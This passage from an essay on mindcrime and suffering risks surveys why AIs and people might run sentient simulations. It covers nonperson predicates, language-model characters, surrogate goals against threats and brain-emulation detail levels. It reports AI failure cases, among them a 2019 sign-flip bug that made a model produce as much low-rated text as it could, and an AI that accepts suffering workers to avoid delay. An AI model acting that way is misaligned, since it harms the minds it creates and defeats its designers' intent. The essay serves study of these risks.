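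Yudkowsky replies that a model can leave out a lot and still be someone. Labelling part of a model "abstract" doesn't remove it from the computation, and the parts may still interact in the way that gives rise to a mind. Arbital adds that creating a sapient being almost certainly doesn't require simulating individual neurons. The AI might therefore model some parts of a person abstractly and the rest in enough detail to create someone. For example, an AI predicting whether a widow will sell her house might reduce her eyesight and digestion to a few probabilities but simulate her grief step by step, because her grief determines her decision.

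This reply shows that efficiency doesn't guarantee safety, but not that mindcrime is likely, because neither the essay nor the Arbital page identifies a prediction that an AI could make only by running something like a person. Arbital does argue that with infinite computing power, the most accurate models of humans would almost certainly involve simulating many versions of them, and that we don't know how close to that limit a real AI would have to come before it started simulating people. But infinite computing power removes the main reason not to simulate people, which is the amount of computation required, whereas a real AI would always have some reason to save computation.

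The reply also makes it harder to say how many victims there would be. If a single abstract model covers all the ways Fred might be, and that model can suffer, there may be one sufferer instead of the particle filter's thousand. But models that need less computation would let the AI consider more possibilities, which is why Arbital expects efficient AIs to consider especially large numbers of hypothetical people.

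### A test for programs that aren't people

If we knew which programs were people, we could forbid an AI to run them. Yudkowsky proposes something less demanding, which he calls a nonperson predicate. This is a test *N* that takes a program *c* and returns either 0 or 1, with one strict requirement:

if c is a person, then N(c) = 1.

A result of 0 therefore means that the program is definitely not a person. A result of 1 means only "don't know", and the test may return it for many harmless programs. These false alarms are acceptable as long as the test never returns 0 for a program that is a person. The AI could also use several tests, since a 0 from any one of them would be enough to rule out that the program is a person.

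A useless test can easily satisfy the requirement. A test that always answers "don't know" never makes a mistake. Arbital's *Nonperson predicate* mentions another, which approves only rocks. A useful test has to approve programs complicated enough to predict people well, and Yudkowsky admits he has no such test.

The most basic difficulty is that the builders need to know something reliable about what consciousness requires. Knowing one thing that every conscious program must have would be enough, even without a complete theory, because they could then approve programs that lack it. But Yudkowsky suspects that people can't clear up half of their confusion about consciousness without clearing up the rest.

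Approving whole categories of programs is also risky. Arbital points out that even a simulation of planets moving under gravity could in principle run a person, if it contained an enormous system of planets arranged to work as a computer. The same problem affects any Turing-complete category, meaning one whose programs can together carry out any computation that a computer can.

An AI that is trying hard to predict people might find such loopholes without looking for them. If the test blocks the best method of modelling Fred, the AI will use the next best method that the test allows. According to Arbital, that method is unusually likely to be an odd program that contains a mind in a form the test's designers didn't imagine.

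Another problem, which Bogdan Butnaru noticed, is that the test could itself create a person. The obvious way to find out whether a program is conscious is to run it and ask, but if it is conscious, running it has already created the person. Even a test that only analyses the program might be complicated enough to produce a mind. As Butnaru explains on Arbital, we would want to check that the test was safe before using it, but we couldn't use the test to check itself without first knowing that this check was safe, and so on.

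The alternative is to build an AI that doesn't model minds in detail. Arbital describes a "behaviorist" AI that could use only an approved list of simple models of people. It might still be very good at engineering, but an AI with a crude idea of people may also have a crude idea of what they want. Kumar and Garrabrant, in *Thoughts on Human Models*, note that much safety research relies on an AI learning a model grounded in how humans express their values. This model could be fairly simple, but the more faithfully it represented what we want, the harder it would be to keep simple.

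Arbital also suggests storing the models instead of deleting them, and trying to make sure they are happy. Storing them might address the objection that deleting them is killing, but it would not undo any suffering that had already happened.

### Why not ask the AI?

Arbital warns that asking a sufficiently intelligent AI which programs are people could cause the harm the question was meant to prevent. Suppose we ask the AI to predict what we would conclude about personhood if we thought about it for a thousand years. It might well answer by simulating people who spend a thousand years thinking about it. To ask safely, we would need to tell the AI which simulations to avoid, which is what we were hoping to learn.

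A commenter on the page, whom Yudkowsky addresses as Paul, finds this implausible. He considers the first AI that can predict reasonably well how Yudkowsky would answer questions of the form "Might this be mindcrime?" and asks why it would contain any suffering people. The AI only has to recognise most useful programs as safe and flag all the dangerous ones as doubtful. Paul thinks that even a primitive understanding of Yudkowsky's views would be enough to avoid the worst offences. For instance, the AI could easily tell that Yudkowsky would dislike it running a literal simulation of him for a thousand years. In borderline cases, it could ask him or choose another method.

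Yudkowsky answers on Arbital that an AI could learn much of what he has said about consciousness and still not know how to apply it to an unfamiliar program. He thinks training an AI to make these judgements by brute force might easily involve simulating trillions of versions of him.

Today's language models give Paul some support. They can describe Yudkowsky's views on mindcrime fairly well after learning from text, though nobody built them to simulate a thousand years of philosophy. But describing someone's views is much easier than classifying a strange program correctly every time, which the safeguard would require. Paul seems right that an AI could avoid the obvious cases, but Yudkowsky's worry remains for programs that look nothing like a person.

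### Is mindcrime big enough to be an s-risk?

Writers disagree about whether mindcrime counts as an s-risk, partly because they use "astronomical" differently. Arbital says that mindcrime would not be an astronomical disaster, since it would leave humanity's descendants and their future among the stars intact. But it also says that mindcrime could be orders of magnitude worse than all human tragedy to date, which is close to the historical definition of an s-risk. Kaj Sotala counts mindcrime as a route to s-risks in the Future of Life Institute's podcast interview *Astronomical Future Suffering and Superintelligence* (2018). His examples include simulations run for scientific purposes or to blackmail someone.

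If 100 billion people have ever lived, for an average of 30 years each, human history adds up to 3 trillion person-years. If the AI ran its 8 trillion candidates at normal human speed for a year, they would live through 8 trillion person-years, nearly three times as many. If they were also about as unhappy as people in the past, their suffering would exceed all human suffering so far, but not vastly. After a century it would be more than 250 times as great, which plausibly meets the historical definition if we leave animals out of the baseline. If the AI ran each candidate for only an hour a day, the first year's person-years would be about a ninth of the human total.

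The amount of harm depends greatly on how long the AI keeps simulating people. A comment on *Superintelligence 12* describes an AI that simulates people only until it is mature enough to see that its own values forbid it. The commenter regards the harm done by then as large, but far outweighed by the AI's later benefits. If the AI's values never led it to stop, the harm might outweigh any good it did. Another commenter doubts that mind crime belongs in Bostrom's chapter, because the chapter is about failures that end humanity's chances, and humans could carry on with their lives while mind crime was happening.

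Under the relative definition, mindcrime confined to Earth would rarely count as a suffering risk unless we expect little other suffering. If we expect much more, the AI would have to spread through space and keep modelling people in the same way for its mindcrime to count. Arbital mentions the option of ignoring mindcrime until humanity reaches the stars, on the grounds that until then it is small compared with what is at stake.

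### Characters voiced by language models

Language models already predict what people will say, so some writers have asked whether mindcrime could be happening now. A chatbot's assistant is itself a character. *LLMs roleplay characters* explains that the company decides how the assistant should behave, and the underlying model has to infer what kind of person acts like that. The same model can play a grieving father if a user asks it to.

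Bostrom and Shulman compare this to acting. They think a contented digital actor could permissibly play someone in pain, as human actors do. But if the actor used a kind of "method acting" that created a model of the character inside its own mind, the character might suffer while the actor felt no discomfort. Whether a language model creates suffering when it writes the father's lines would therefore depend on what it computes to write them. It might have learned only which words usually follow which in stories about grief, or training might have led it to compute something that works like grief because that improves its predictions.

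In *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations*, Keeling and Street (2026) ask whether such characters are continuing entities with beliefs, desires and intentions. They use the term illusionism for the sceptical view that the character exists only as a projection in the user's mind, and they identify the philosopher Jonathan Birch (2025) as a defender of it. Birch argues that, because of how companies run these systems, several language models may contribute to a single character. One machine might produce the father's first reply and a different machine his second, so no single thing producing the conversation would be the father.

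This is a good reason to doubt that there is a lasting father who remembers his loss from one message to the next, but a weaker reason to doubt that anything suffers, because suffering can be brief. *One reason why we might be especially uncertain about AI* describes a "Simulacra View", adapted from work by Murray Shanahan (2025), on which each processing event in a conversation has its own subject of welfare. If that were true, a long conversation would create and discard many subjects, as the particle filter does with its Freds. But the view is about how to count the subjects if there are any, and is not a reason to think that there are.

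Sceptics can also point to novels. Grace Kind discusses Clark, an openly fictional character voiced by a language model, and asks whether it would be wrong to give him tragic personal news. She says it is easy to answer no, because we don't rewrite the endings of novels to make the characters happier. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) considers a similar objection to its own position, that if software agents in a virtual world can have beliefs, desires and welfare, it seems that a novelist's fully imagined characters could have them too. Most people will take this as a reason to doubt that the software agents have them. The essay *Mental Models Of People Can Be People* instead argues that novelists who are good at characterisation probably often create conscious beings in their heads.

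The comparison with novels offers limited reassurance because a language model computes something each time it produces a character's next word, while a printed novel computes nothing. Anna Karenina can't suffer on the page, whatever may have happened in Tolstoy's head while he wrote. We can't tell from a character's words whether the model's computation involves any suffering, because a model that has learned from human writing will produce convincing complaints either way. A commenter on *LLMs cannot usefully be moral patients* agrees that the text isn't a message from whatever lies behind the character, but rejects the conclusion that we can't learn anything about an AI's welfare. The evidence would have to come from studying what happens inside the model while it writes.

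## Who else might run simulated people in large numbers, and why?

An AI might run simulated minds to improve its forecasts. Historians, generals, employers, mourners and tyrants might also have reasons to run them. Most of these people would not want to make anyone suffer. Several could use animals or simple programs just as well as people, and some might be able to get what they want without creating any minds.

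### Rerunning the past

Bostrom (2003), in *Are you living in a computer simulation?*, imagines later generations using immensely powerful computers to simulate their ancestors. His ancestor simulations cover the entire mental history of humankind, in enough detail for the simulated people to be conscious. Their surroundings can be much less detailed. The simulators could leave out the inside of the Earth, and could fill in microscopic details only when someone is about to look through a microscope.

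A historian who wanted to know whether the First World War was bound to happen would learn little from one rerun. She would have to restart the simulation many times with small changes and count how often war broke out. If she reran all of history each time, every run would contain roughly as much human suffering as the original, because the same sorts of famines and plagues would occur. A thousand runs would contain about a thousand times as much. If we leave animals out of the comparison, that plausibly meets the historical definition of an s-risk.

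Bostrom mentions two possibilities that would reduce the suffering, though he doesn't propose them for that purpose. A selective simulation would model only a few people fully and make everyone else "shadow-people", with just enough detail to fool the fully simulated people. He is unsure how much less computation shadow-people would need, or whether anything could pass for a human without being conscious. Simulators could also skip parts of someone's life and supply false memories of the missing parts. A historian could in principle skip every toothache this way, but she would still need to know what the patient said and did during it, and working that out might take the same computation that produces the pain.

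Biologists could use even more runs, and their simulations wouldn't need to include humans. Tomasik and DiGiovanni both describe civilisations that want to know what other intelligent life might exist. Earth offers only one example of evolution, so such a civilisation might simulate life on many planets and count how often intelligence appears. A rough estimate needs perhaps ten successes, so if intelligence appears on one planet in a million, the civilisation would need about ten million runs. Each might include hundreds of millions of years of animal life, and Tomasik notes that most wild animals die painful deaths soon after birth.

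DiGiovanni argues that the detail that makes these simulations accurate might also make the creatures in them sentient. The researchers might then leave the suffering in, either to preserve accuracy or to save themselves trouble. He compares this to animal testing and to past experiments on people who hadn't consented. Research ethics has since become stricter about both. Many questions about evolution can also be answered without modelling a nervous system. For example, a biologist can follow the spread of a gene with a few equations. The origin of intelligence may be harder to study this way, because animals' behaviour affects which of them survive.

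### Would an advanced civilisation want to?

Bostrom's paper is best known for suggesting that we might be living in a simulation ourselves, but its conclusion has three parts. He argues that at least one of these statements is true:

1. Almost no civilisations at our level reach a "posthuman" stage, at which they have most of the technology that physical laws and available resources allow.
2. Almost no posthuman civilisations are interested in running ancestor simulations.
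3. Almost all people with experiences like ours live in simulations.

The argument assumes that a sufficiently detailed simulation of a brain would be conscious. Let *f_P* be the fraction of civilisations that reach the posthuman stage, *f_I* the fraction of those that are interested, and *N* the average number of ancestor simulations that an interested civilisation runs. The fraction of people who are simulated is then

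f_sim = f_P f_I N / (f_P f_I N + 1),

where the 1 stands for each civilisation's original, unsimulated history. Suppose that one civilisation in ten reaches the posthuman stage, that one in a hundred of those is interested, and that each interested one runs a million simulations. Then *f_P f_I N* is 1,000, and 1,000 out of every 1,001 people are simulated. Bostrom expects *N* to be enormous, given the computing power such civilisations would have. So unless *f_P* or *f_I* is close to zero, *f_sim* is close to one. He suggests dividing our confidence roughly evenly among the three statements.

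The first two statements matter most for anyone worried about what our own descendants will do, because they describe the two ways in which ancestor simulations might never happen. Our descendants might never become able to run them, or might not want to. But Bostrom counts a civilisation as interested if it contains even a few individuals who want to run them, have the resources and are free to act. A civilisation could therefore count as interested even if nearly everyone in it found the idea repugnant.

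One reason Bostrom considers for why nobody might run ancestor simulations is that advanced civilisations might all come to regard them as immoral because of the suffering in them. He doubts this, since we tend to regard the existence of the human race as a good thing, and adds that a moral consensus would prevent simulations only if the civilisation could enforce a ban. His point about enforcement is convincing. The other is weaker, because someone can be glad that humanity exists and still object to recreating the Black Death in a simulation for research.

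Posthumans might also lose interest. Bostrom suggests that they might find our desires silly, or find games and spectacles a less efficient source of pleasure than stimulating the brain's reward centres directly. They might also be so much more intelligent than we are that ancestor simulations would have no scientific value for them. This last reason resembles the efficiency objection to mindcrime. But even a very intelligent civilisation might need to run a simulation to learn how a chaotic sequence of events would turn out, since intelligence alone may not be enough to predict it.

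Bostrom also raises a more speculative reason for restraint. Simulators can't be certain that they aren't simulated themselves, and whoever runs their world might reward or punish them for how they treat others. This would deter cruelty only among simulators who took the possibility seriously and expected their own simulators to disapprove of it.

These reasons mostly concern curiosity and entertainment. A civilisation that had lost all interest in its ancestors might still run simulated people to help plan wars or to do work.

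### Planning for war

Tomasik suggests that AIs in conflict might simulate battles to choose their moves. His example is an improved form of Monte Carlo tree search, which lets a program choose a move without checking every possible continuation. The program picks a promising move, plays the game forward from there, often partly at random, and records the result. It repeats this thousands of times, gradually favoring the moves that have turned out well.

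Tomasik contrasts such battles with the primitive ones that a computer opponent simulates in the video game *Total War: Rome II*. An AI preparing for a real war might simulate battles in far more detail, because the outcome can depend on whether frightened soldiers hold their ground. If it ran 10,000 battles with 1,000 soldiers on each side before making one decision, it would simulate 20 million soldiers' experiences of combat, assuming they had any. Many of those battles would be disasters that never happen in reality, because the program has to try bad moves to reject them.

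Tomasik expects better methods to replace this one, but thinks planning will always need simulations of some kind. These need not simulate soldiers. Military planners can work with casualty rates and supply figures, and game-playing programs can use a trained network to estimate who is winning instead of playing every game to the end. Simulating each soldier in fine detail may also be pointless when the enemy's intentions are uncertain. The worry is therefore strongest for wars where individual psychology decides the outcome and no simpler model captures it.

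### Copied workers

An employer who needed a thousand accountants could scan one good accountant and run a thousand copies. Sotala and Gloor say that Robin Hanson's book *The Age of Em* (2016) describes an economy of brain emulations who work most of the time but are generally happy. They object that his optimism depends on a lucky coincidence between what is profitable and what is good for the workers. They also cite Bostrom's point in *Superintelligence* that we can't be sure happy minds are the most productive, since anxious or unhappy ones might get more done.

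A small difference in output could matter a great deal because employers could copy whichever version of a worker did best. Suppose a firm starts with one anxious copy for every thousand calm ones, and that anxious copies do 2% more work. If it assigns each month's copies in proportion to the previous month's output, the ratio of anxious to calm copies after *t* months is

r = 0.001 × 1.02^t.

The anxious copies become the majority after about 349 months, or 29 years. If the firm reassigned copies every day, this would take less than a year. Nobody in this example wants anxious workers, and the managers might not know they have them.

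By the same arithmetic, firms would choose calm workers if calm workers did better, as they may in jobs that require judgement or patience. Firms could also agree to standards, or a government could impose them. DiGiovanni is less reassured, because slave owners tolerated immense suffering for cheap labour, and people in power might treat digital workers the same way. He thinks much depends on how easily designers could make minds that work well without suffering. If it were very easy, the problem would probably go away without any special effort.

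Emulated people may also be uncompetitive. A human brain does many things that an accountant's job doesn't require, and a specialised program could leave them out. As a precedent, Sotala and Gloor mention that machines reduced the demand for forced labour. This is reassuring only if whatever replaces emulated people can't suffer.

### Programs that suffer as they work

Tomasik worries about "suffering subroutines", such as worker robots or internal assistants that an AI builds and that might suffer. Pain teaches animals to avoid damage, and evolution may have produced it because it was a simple way to do that. An AI might give its workers something similar for the same reason. Sotala and Gloor add that such workers might have negative feelings without positive ones. They draw on a psychological theory that fear and disgust prompt specific responses, while joy encourages open-ended play that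 builds skills and friendships, so an AI building obedient tools might have no reason to give them joy.

The Center on Long-Term Risk's *A Dialogue on Suffering Subroutines* (2013) is a conversation between Tomasik and a sceptic called Alice. Tomasik imagines an AI that divides a physics problem among many research teams, which compete for computing power by producing good results. The AI could motivate the teams with rewards, or with constant discomfort that a discovery briefly relieves. If both methods worked equally well, a designer who cared could choose the kinder one and give up little.

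Alice asks why the components of an AI would compete, since they all serve the same goal. Tomasik replies that competition may be useful even inside a single brain, and that consciousness may not require it anyway. He relies on global workspace theory, according to which information becomes conscious when the brain broadcasts it to many of its parts at once. Many ordinary systems, including stock exchanges and the evening news, also broadcast information this way, and he won't rule out that they are slightly conscious. Many readers will see this as a reason to doubt the theory, or at least to doubt applying it so loosely. Alice also suggests that an AI could solve many problems directly with mathematics, without agent-like components. Tomasik doubts that this would work for messy problems with a lot of data.

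Even an AI with good intentions might accept suffering subroutines if avoiding them would slow it down. Sotala and Gloor cite Bostrom's estimate that 10^14 potential lives are lost for each second of delay in colonising space. A classical utilitarian AI that took this literally would count a day's delay as a loss of more than 8 × 10^18 lives. It might therefore decide not to spend time redesigning its robots so that they didn't suffer.

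### Bringing back the dead

Some people pay to have their brains preserved in the hope that a future technology will revive them, and their descendants might want to bring back others who made no such arrangement. Restoring everyone who has ever lived would mean simulating about 100 billion people. It would also be one of the few projects that need human minds in particular, since a grieving daughter wants her own father back rather than a general-purpose mind.

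The people behind such a project would presumably want the dead to be happy, so most of the danger would come from the method. If too little information about a dead person survives, the builders might have to test many candidates, as the particle filter does, by running each one through the known events of the person's life, including illness and bereavement. With a thousand candidates for each of 100 billion people, they would run 100 trillion lives and discard most of them as failures. Less ambitious builders might accept a rough likeness and start each person's new life in comfortable surroundings. This would involve far less suffering, but the daughter might doubt that the likeness was her father.

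Affection also limits how many of the dead would be simulated. People miss those they knew, and few would spend a fortune to revive a stranger who died thousands of years ago.

### Cruelty and punishment

In all the cases so far, the suffering is a side effect, but Althaus and Baumann (2020), in *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors*, are concerned with people who might want it. They focus on Machiavellianism, narcissism, psychopathy and sadism, four traits that tend to occur together. They argue that Hitler, Stalin and Mao seem to have shared such traits, and that people who have them often seek power and may be good at getting it. A sadistic ruler with the technology to create minds could cause suffering on a larger scale than any earlier tyrant. If he also controlled the whole world and used mind uploading to escape death, nobody would be left to restrain him.

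Althaus and Baumann acknowledge that historians may look harder for signs of malevolence in leaders who did great harm, and that political instability and extremist ideologies might explain the atrocities better than anyone's personality does. They still think personality makes a difference under autocracy, because some autocrats have governed comparatively well.

It is less clear that a sadist who enjoys watching one enemy suffer would also want a trillion victims whom no one could ever watch. Sotala and Gloor suggest a less centralised route to large numbers of victims, in which the first powerful AI gives every living person a planet or galaxy and makes no rules about what they do there. Among billions of owners, some would probably be cruel. Sotala and Gloor also imagine online games set in simulated wars, where players kill thousands of sentient characters. Most players might be just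 as satisfied with characters who felt nothing.

The desire to punish is far more common than sadism. DiGiovanni notes that people often think wrongdoers deserve to suffer more than is necessary to reform them or deter others. Hostility towards outsiders can strengthen this feeling, and a dictator may find harsh punishment useful for displaying power. The authorities could copy a simulated prisoner or keep one alive indefinitely, so a sentence would have no practical limit. However, many people who believe in retribution also believe that a punishment should fit the crime, which rules out endless suffering for anything a human could do in a lifetime. The danger comes mainly from those who reject that limit, or who want to punish an enormous number of people.

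### Threats between powerful agents

Someone who takes no pleasure in suffering might still threaten to cause it. If Alice cares about suffering and Bob wants her resources, he can threaten to create minds that suffer unless she hands them over. The more minds he threatens to create, the stronger the threat. The minds don't have to be human, as long as Alice cares about them.

A simple model helps to explain why threats might be carried out even though that leaves both sides worse off. Let *p* be the probability that Alice gives in, *G* what Bob gains if she does, and *C* what it costs him to carry out the threat if she doesn't. If he always keeps his word, making the threat pays on average when

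pG > (1 − p)C.

With *p* = 0.9, *G* = 100 and *C* = 50, the left side is 90 and the right side is 5, so Bob makes the threat. One time in ten Alice refuses, perhaps because she thinks he is bluffing, and the suffering happens. Software makes this worse if creating minds takes Bob few resources, because *C* is then small however much Alice dreads the result. But if Alice could convince Bob that she never gives in, *p* would be zero and he would have no reason to threaten her. DiGiovanni notes that AIs would have an incentive to compromise, since they would all be worse off after a conflict, but he expects the known causes of war between rational humans to apply to them too.

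#### Surrogate goals

A surrogate goal is an extra goal that an agent adopts so that others will threaten that goal and leave alone what it originally cared about. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements* traces the idea to unpublished work by Caspar Oesterheld in 2016. In the example that Baumann, in *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*, gives, Alice wants money but cares even more about staying alive, so Bob could threaten to kill her. She therefore makes herself care intensely about preventing the existence of a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 centimetres across. If *U* is her original measure of how good an outcome is, and *V* measures how well she avoids the sphere, she now acts on

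U′ = U + V.

Bob can then threaten to make the sphere. Ideally *p*, *G* and *C* all stay the same, so he gains as much as he would have from the old threat, and Alice still loses her money if she gives in. But if she refuses and he carries out the threat, he only makes a useless platinum sphere. An AI that cared about suffering could use a surrogate goal in the same way to draw threats away from simulated minds.

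Baumann sets out several conditions for this to work. The sphere must be something that hardly ever occurs otherwise, or Alice will waste effort on preventing it. Her new goal must be separate from the old ones, so that Bob can't threaten both with a single act. He must also believe she has the new goal, although once she has adopted it she will want to keep it secret. The change should make threats neither more nor less profitable. If it made them more profitable, Alice would attract more of them, and if it made them less profitable, Bob might punish her for adopting the new goal by attacking what she originally cared about.

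The last condition is especially difficult to meet because the price of platinum may change, and what is cheap for one threatener may be expensive for another. Baumann's *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals* identifies private information as a major obstacle, since the two sides usually won't know exactly how a threat against one goal compares with a threat against the other. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who independently proposed a similar idea, thinks it fails because once Alice truly cares about spheres, she has a motive to protect that goal with another surrogate, and so on. Baumann replies that Alice could also make herself care about keeping her new goals as they are.

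He thinks the proposal is more realistic for advanced AIs than for humans, who can't easily choose what to care about. An AI could have a surrogate goal from the start, and a threatener might check that the goal was genuine by running a faithful simulation of the AI. If the AI was sentient, that check would create a simulated mind.

### An AI that almost shares our values

Most goals that an AI might have by mistake have nothing to do with suffering. An AI whose only goal was to make paperclips might create suffering minds as tools, but it would not pursue suffering for its own sake. DiGiovanni argues that an AI whose designers had nearly succeeded in giving it human values could be more dangerous in this respect, because suffering would already be important to its decisions, and a small error could make it pursue suffering instead of preventing it.

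A minor version of this has already happened. DiGiovanni describes a 2019 case in which OpenAI tried to train a language model to avoid text that people rated poorly, but a bug reversed the sign of the goal and the model produced as much of that text as it could. In the notation above, the same error would make an AI meant to maximise *U* maximise −*U* instead. If *U* measured everything that humans value, the result might be far worse than extinction.

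An AI could also make a subtler error. It might misunderstand happiness and fill the universe with minds that it wrongly believed were happy. Or it might learn its values from history and adopt some that we have abandoned. Sotala and Gloor mention Victorian critics who opposed anaesthesia in childbirth because they feared it would cause improper dreams, which they thought worse than the pain. An AI that gave such views too much weight might preserve suffering for reasons that hardly anyone now accepts.

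This kind of failure requires quite a specific mistake, which leaves the AI competent and concerned with minds but wrong about what is good for them. Developers would also have strong reasons to test for a reversed goal before giving an AI any power. They might be able to choose goals that are safe even if reversed. Baumann describes a suggestion by Stuart Armstrong, who picks two excellent outcomes, B₁ and B₂, and defines

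U(B₁) = 1, U(B₂) = −1, and U = 0 for everything else.

Under certain assumptions about which combinations of outcomes are possible, an AI that maximises *U* brings about B₁ and one that minimises it brings about B₂, so a sign error would do no harm. But someone has to describe two excellent futures precisely enough for an AI to aim at them, and describing even one was the designers' original problem.

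### How the motives compare

The motives differ in whether they need humans in particular and in what role suffering plays.

| Motive | Does it need humans? | Role of suffering |
|---|---|---|
| Research on human history | Yes | Side effect that is hard to remove without changing the history |
| Research on evolution | No | Side effect, avoidable if simpler models are enough |
| Planning for war | Only if the fighters are human | Side effect, avoidable if simpler models are enough |
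| Copied workers | At first, until other programs do the work better | Side effect, avoidable if contented workers are as productive |
| Suffering subroutines | No | Side effect, avoidable if other signals work as well |
| Bringing back the dead | Yes | Unwanted, and avoidable except perhaps while testing guesses |
| Sadism | No | The aim |
| Punishment | Usually, if the offenders are human | The aim |
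| Threats | No | A means to an end, perhaps avoidable with surrogate goals |
| An AI that almost shares our values | Depends on the error | The aim, or a result of the AI's mistakes |

Two of the motives for simulating humans are limited in scale, because there are only so many dead people to bring back and only so many offenders to punish, unless someone copies them. Research on human history has no such limit, but Bostrom gives more reasons why a civilisation might lose interest in it than he gives for any other motive. Simulated evolution and suffering subroutines could involve more minds than any of these, and none of those minds would have to be people. Someone who worried only about simulated humans might therefore overlook most of the simulated minds that could suffer.

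Someone who wanted to cause suffering could design minds to suffer as intensely as possible, while an employer or a biologist would have no reason to. In his Center on Long-Term Risk talk, Max Daniel says that evil intent accounts for only a tiny part of what we should worry about. He may well be right that it is a less likely cause than accidents or conflict, but it could still account for more of the expected suffering. If deliberate cruelty were a hundred times less likely than an accident that used the same computing power, but caused a thousand times as much suffering, the expected suffering from it would be ten times as great.

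## How much detail must a model of a human brain contain?

Nobody knows how much of a brain's detail an emulation has to copy. Large computers might soon be able to run a human emulation at normal speed if it only had to reproduce the connections between neurons and the timing of their signals, but no foreseeable computer could run one that had to follow every molecule. Most specialists expect the answer to lie between these extremes, but nobody has yet produced a faithful emulation of any animal, even a worm with 300 neurons.

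### Eleven levels of detail

Sandberg and Bostrom's roadmap, which followed a 2007 workshop at the Future of Humanity Institute, sets out eleven levels of detail for modelling a brain. From level 4 onwards, each level keeps the details of the one before and adds finer ones. The table gives the roadmap's estimates of the computing power and memory needed to simulate one human brain at normal speed. An operation in the table is a single piece of arithmetic, such as adding two numbers.

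| Level | What the model keeps track of | Operations per second | Memory (terabytes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Information and how the brain processes it | No estimate | No estimate |
| 2 | Brain regions and their connections | No estimate | 0.00003 |
| 3 | Average activity of groups of neurons | 10^15 | 50 |
| 4 | Individual neurons, their connections and when they fire | 10^18 | 8,000 |
| 5 | Voltages, currents and ion channels in small compartments of each neuron | 10^22 | 10,000 |
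| 6 | Concentrations of neurotransmitters and products of metabolism | 10^25 | 10^6 |
| 7 | Concentrations of proteins, and gene activity | 10^26 | 10^7 |
| 8 | States of groups of linked proteins | 10^27 | 10^8 |
| 9 | Where in the cell those groups are | 10^30 | 10^9 |
| 10 | Positions and velocities of single molecules | 10^43 | 3 × 10^14 |
| 11 | Quantum interactions | No estimate | No estimate |

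Each processing estimate is the product of three numbers: the number of parts in the model (*N*), the number of operations needed to update one part (*c*), and the number of times per second each part must be updated (*r*).

operations per second = N × c × r

At level 3, the model has 10^13 connections between groups of neurons. It updates each one a hundred times a second, using one operation per update, so it needs 10^15 operations a second. At level 5, it has 10^15 compartments and updates each one ten thousand times a second, using a thousand operations per update, so it needs 10^22 operations a second. At level 10, it has 10^25 molecules, which move so fast that it must update them 10^15 times a second. That is ten billion times as many parts as at level 5, updated a hundred billion times as often.

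All these figures are rough. For example, the roadmap's table gives 10^18 for level 4, but its factors (10^15 connections, ten operations and a thousand updates) multiply to 10^19.

Simulating the body and its surroundings adds little to the total computation. Sandberg and Bostrom estimate that a simulated body would take on the order of a hundred trillion operations per second, and surroundings realistic enough to fool the senses would take several hundred trillion. Together these are about a thousandth of the level 4 figure, or less. They think a human could perhaps adapt to much cruder surroundings, but would probably find them confining. An operator would therefore save very little computation by keeping simulated people in a bleak virtual room.

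In a 2020 report for the foundation Open Philanthropy, Joseph Carlsmith instead estimated how much computing power would be enough to do the brain's tasks as well as the brain does, by any method. He thought that 10^15 operations per second would more likely than not be enough, given the right software, and that there was less than a one in ten chance of needing more than 10^21. His range starts so low because a program can do a task without copying the way a brain does it. A pocket calculator, for example, uses almost no computing power but multiplies large numbers better than people do. Carlsmith's estimate is therefore about AI systems with human abilities, and would apply to simulated people only if a mind can exist without the brain's own workings.

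### Where can the model stop?

Emulation relies on what Sandberg and Bostrom call scale separation, meaning that below some level, the finer details don't affect what happens above it. Computers have this property, so an emulator for an old games console can reproduce the logic of the console's chips and ignore the electrons moving through them. Turbulent fluids lack it, so nobody can predict the large swirls without modelling the small ones. Sandberg and Bostrom accept that whole brain emulation would be infeasible if brains, too, had no level below which a model could ignore the details.

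An informal poll at the 2007 workshop produced a rough consensus on levels 4 to 6. Two participants were more optimistic about coarser models, and two thought the first emulations might need some elements of level 8 or 9. A poll of workshop guests is weak evidence, and the consensus range is wide, since the computing estimates for levels 4 and 6 differ by a factor of ten million.

The answer may also depend on what the emulation is for. John Fiala, who proposed the scheme of levels, thought a model would need at least level 4 to capture what is specific to one person's brain, while others at the workshop said level 5. *Functional Tests Guide Complex "Fidelity" Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation* (Linssen and Koene, 2025) gives an example of how chemistry can matter to individuality. A gene called COMT affects how the front of the brain breaks down dopamine, and researchers have linked one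 common variant to better working memory. A model without dopamine might still work as a mind, but it would leave out the cause of that difference between two people.

Large brains may tolerate more error than small ones. A commenter on the essay *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* points out that engineers can often delete parts of an artificial neural network, or add noise to it, without breaking it. In a network of 100 neurons, each one may have a special job, whereas in a much larger network many may be interchangeable. Another commenter replies that such damage is mostly random, while a mistake about chemistry would affect the whole brain in the same direction. For example, a ten-thousandth of a gram of LSD is enough to change a person's experience dramatically. The first commenter answers that LSD also has obvious effects on small groups of neurons in a dish, so builders could catch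 a mistake of that kind early. This answer is reasonable, but only for signals that the builders think to test.

### Mapping, recording and modelling

To build an emulation, researchers need a map of the brain's wiring, recordings of its activity, and a model that turns the two into behaviour. The map, or connectome, shows which neurons connect and through how many synapses, the contact points between them. It leaves out how strongly and how quickly the neurons affect each other. Recordings help to fill in those numbers, and they also give the builders something to check the finished model against. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, describe how far each kind of work had come:

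| Animal | Neurons | Wiring map | Single neurons recorded together | Models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worm (*C. elegans*) | 300 | About ten complete maps | About half | Reproduce a few behaviours |
| Fruit fly | 140,000 | Complete for a female's brain and a male's brain and nerve cord | Tens of thousands | Predict which circuits drive feeding and grooming |
| Mouse | 70 million | A cubic millimetre, about 0.2% of the brain | About a million, all in the cortex | Detailed models of pieces of cortex |
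| Human | 86 billion | A cubic millimetre, about 0.00007% of the brain | Very small areas, in patients | Very simple networks approaching full size |

Scientists map dead tissue, so they can take as long as they need, and AI programs now trace most of the neurons through the microscope images. The cost of mapping has fallen from about $16,500 per neuron for the original worm map to about $100 in recent work on zebrafish larvae. At $100 per neuron, mapping the 86 billion neurons in a human brain would still cost $8.6 trillion, and mammalian neurons are larger and harder to trace. Images of the whole brain would fill at least a billion one-terabyte drives.

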